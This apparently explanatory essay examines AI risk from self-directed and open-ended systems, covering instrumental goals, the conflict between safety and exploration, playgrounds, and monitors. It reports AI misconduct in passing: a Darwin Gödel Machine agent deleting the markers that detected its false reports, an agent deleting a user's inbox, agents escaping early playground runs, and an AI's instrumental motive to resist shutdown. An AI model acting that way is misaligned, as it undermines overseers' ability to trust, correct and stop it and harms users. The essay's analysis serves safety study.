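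Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the second premise, it means skill at achieving a given goal. A chess program has that skill but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply.

They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. They argue that an AI would have to resemble the general to threaten humanity, but that an AI able to rethink its situation so broadly should also be able to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. It might then give up a goal that required killing everyone.

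The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes emphasises learning instead. Humans went from making stone tools 100,000 years ago to making nuclear weapons with much the same brains, because they accumulated knowledge. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes judged that public AI models at the time did not combine generating ideas, selecting good ones and accumulating them without limit to any significant degree.

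*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* gives a reason this might be hard to fix. A language model could think about a question and then train on its own conclusion. Byrnes says this might work a little, but he expects the model to lock in its mistakes, build on them and eventually get worse. R-Zero, which trained on its own majority votes and declined after a few rounds, fits this prediction quite well. The 200-round run on mathematical proofs kept improving, but a computer checked every proof, and Byrnes's prediction is about learning without such a checker.

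These are good reasons to think that self-direction affects how much an AI could do alone, but neither argument supports the premise in its broad form. Byrnes expects open-ended learning to arrive at some point, and Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only the foot soldier's kind of intelligence could do great damage, and perhaps cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

### Why an assigned goal can be enough

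The simplest objection is that a person can supply the goal. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* describes two ways a superhuman AI could become dangerous. Someone could deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic, or someone's instructions could make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The AI doesn't have to invent the original goal in either case. A malicious user could also supply some of the judgement the agent lacks by checking on it and redirecting it when it got stuck.

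An agent's persistence can come from the software that runs it. The island agents kept going for thirty hours partly because the harness prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. These prompts can't make an agent good at recovering from a dead end, but many harmful acts require little recovery. An agent with access to important files could delete them almost at once. Yoshua Bengio points out in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that developers also have a strong commercial reason to make agents more persistent, because replacing some human jobs requires agents that can plan over longer tasks.

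The third objection is that an assigned goal can lead an agent to use harmful means. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection in a reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. For example, an AI whose only final goal is to win at Go can't win if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

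On this account, an agent can consider the electricity supply without questioning its goal, because it does so in order to win. Müller and Cannon's own comparison supports this reading. Their general may give up a battle to win the war, but the example doesn't require the general to ask whether the war is worth fighting.

An AI that did reflect on its final goal wouldn't necessarily change it. In Häggström's example, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. There are exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI offers it a huge number of paperclips to switch. Häggström concedes that the matter is less settled if there are objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover.

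This argument assumes an AI with one clear final goal that it pursues consistently. Today's agents fit that assumption poorly, and sometimes keep acting after researchers have removed the task description. But the premise that AI risk depends on agents choosing their own goals fails even without such an AI, because an agent can cause harm by choosing a harmful step toward an ordinary goal. Incidents published in 2026 also suggest this. The revised version of *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents caused harm while doing assigned work, including one that deleted a user's inbox.

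Poor self-direction probably makes some disasters less likely, especially those that would require an AI to act alone for months. It protects much less against misuse, or against an agent that does damage within hours.

### What open-ended systems add

Some hazards do depend on a system that keeps generating new things. Several of the people who have written about them also built the systems. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, include the Clune who proposed AI-generating algorithms and the Lehman who developed novelty search with Stanley. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

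- **The ideal objective** is what the designers really want, including that nobody gets hurt.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents try to achieve, if they can learn for themselves.

In ordinary machine learning, what the designer rewards is usually close to what the designer wants. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about what will eventually produce something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products.

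Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate both gaps with biological evolution, imagining that its purpose was to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. The people it produced want food and sex, but they can overeat or use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard this as simply a failure, because they argue that most of what people value, including justice and creativity, comes from the ability to pursue more than reproduction. This is only partly reassuring for safety, though, since an AI that could abandon its designers' bad incentives could also abandon good ones.

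**Unpredictable products.** Sheth and colleagues derive this hazard from the novelty condition in the definition of open-endedness, which guarantees that some later artifact will be harder to predict. If we measure the error of a prediction as

ℓ = −ln *P*

where *P* is the probability the observer gave to the artifact that appeared, an error of 2 means a probability of about 14%, and an error of 5 means less than 1%. A safety reviewer who approves a system today may therefore have given almost no thought to what it will produce next year.

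Unpredictability is a real problem, but meeting the definition of open-endedness doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. POET's environments were hard to predict, but they were all obstacle courses. The danger depends on what the system can produce, so a search over chemicals or computer programs needs far more caution than a search over terrain. The definition also requires outputs to be learnable, which gives an attentive reviewer some advantage.

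Evidence from biology is also mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues recall that cane toads did great ecological damage in Australia without reducing the problem that prompted their release. But breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. People seem better at shaping what an open-ended process has already produced than at predicting the effects of intervening in one.

The goals of an open-ended system can change as it runs. Sheth and colleagues contrast this with conventional systems, whose goals they describe as static. The contrast is slightly overstated, because an ordinary assistant that keeps notes can also change its behaviour, but the problem is greater when a system is meant to keep changing. The problem can also arise from interactions between parts that are safe separately. For example, several agents that don't want to harm anyone might still end up in a competition where each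 has to harm the others to keep up.

A safety test result may no longer apply if the system later learns new skills or rewrites its tools. A change can even disable the test itself, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers used to detect its false reports. Repeating a run may not reveal what went wrong, because small early differences can make the new run unfold quite differently.

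Sheth and colleagues cite the agent framework OpenClaw as an example of growth outpacing safety work. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public registry grew to over 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This shows how quickly review can fall behind, but the registry belongs to a community of users, so it isn't evidence about a system that invents its own skills.

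Open-ended methods can also improve testing. Researchers have used MAP-Elites to generate many different prompts that expose a model's weaknesses, then trained the model to resist them. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue, rightly, that a model's robustness to known kinds of attack doesn't show how it will behave after it changes.

### Why creativity and control conflict

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a small test that illustrates the conflict. A search must find as many new ways for a robot to move through a maze as it can, without ever trying one that makes the robot hit a wall. This is difficult because the search normally runs a controller to find out whether it will make the robot crash.

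One precaution would be to try only controllers whose behaviour should be close to something already known to be safe, as Sheth and colleagues suggest for open-ended systems more generally. If the permitted difference is very small, the robot may spend a long time slightly varying a route through the middle of a room and never find the narrow gap beside the wall that leads to the rest of the maze. If the permitted difference is larger, it will find the gap sooner but will probably crash on the way. Novelty search makes this conflict between safety and exploration worse because it favours untested behaviour.

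Designers can allow many crashes in a simulated maze because a crash there does almost no harm, but they can't allow as many with an expensive robot near people. Trying each controller in an accurate simulator first would recover some of the novelty lost to this caution, but it would take longer. Sheth and colleagues generalise this into a three-way conflict between speed, novelty and safety, and claim that improving any two must worsen the third. Their examples make such a conflict plausible but don't prove that it is unavoidable, since a better simulator might improve all three.

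### Playgrounds, measures of interest and review

Cloos and colleagues propose developing self-directed agents in safe playgrounds. They recognise that an agent that starts its own activities may be harder to oversee, and that training for play alone could make this worse. They would therefore let agents explore freely in suitable places but have them follow instructions strictly everywhere else, such as when driving a car on a public road. Clawblox, the software behind the island, isolates each agent and records everything it does. When the agents there discovered a way of throwing that the designers hadn't known about, it could affect only simulated blocks.

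This is the most practical reply, and much of the research already works this way. But the playground has to contain the agent reliably, which some early island runs failed to do. The agent also has to behave differently once it leaves. The experienced agents pursued goals that the researchers later set, but the researchers didn't test whether an agent would stop an activity it had chosen when told to.

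Skills learned in a simulation may also fail outside it, because a simulation leaves things out. As a cheap first check, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest moving agents such as POET's walkers to a second simulator with different or more realistic physics, which would expose some failures before anyone built a robot. Containment is also less useful when the product is information. If a system discovers how to make a dangerous virus, an example from Sheth and colleagues, the discovery remains dangerous however well the designers isolated the system.

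Another reply is to let people choose what counts as interesting, either directly, as in Picbreeder, or through a model trained on human judgements. This would help make the system useful as well as safe. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics could end up proving obscure theorems, and one exploring proteins could keep finding useless ones. They want people to be able to steer such a system, but they also want it to show people important surprises, since people can't ask for something they haven't thought of. They consider it an unsolved problem how to direct the system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness.

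Even a perfect measure of interest wouldn't measure safety, because a dangerous discovery can be extremely interesting. A system can also learn to game an imperfect measure. Sheth and colleagues add that if people spend years looking at what a system produces, their preferences may shift towards it, and then their approval no longer provides an independent check.

The last reply is to review each new product before anyone uses it or the system builds on it, but human review is slow. FunSearch, a system that searches for useful computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find a better method for packing items into bins. If each iteration produced one program and each program took a minute to review, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to review them all. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest that inexpensive automatic monitors screen everything and pass suspicious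 cases to more capable reviewers. They also suggest limiting how much more complex each product can be than the last, so that reviewers can keep up.

Open-ended systems are meant to create novel products, and automatic monitors are likely to be least reliable on products unlike anything they have seen. Sheth and colleagues consider monitors that evolve alongside the system, but someone would then have to check the monitors. Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. Hughes and colleagues observe that if a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system stops being open-ended for those people and also becomes unsafe. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep products understandable, but a reviewer could learn to predict a system's products quite well and still miss a harmful use for one of them. If the product is an action, the review has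 to come first, so the agent must wait for permission and loses some of the speed that made it attractive.
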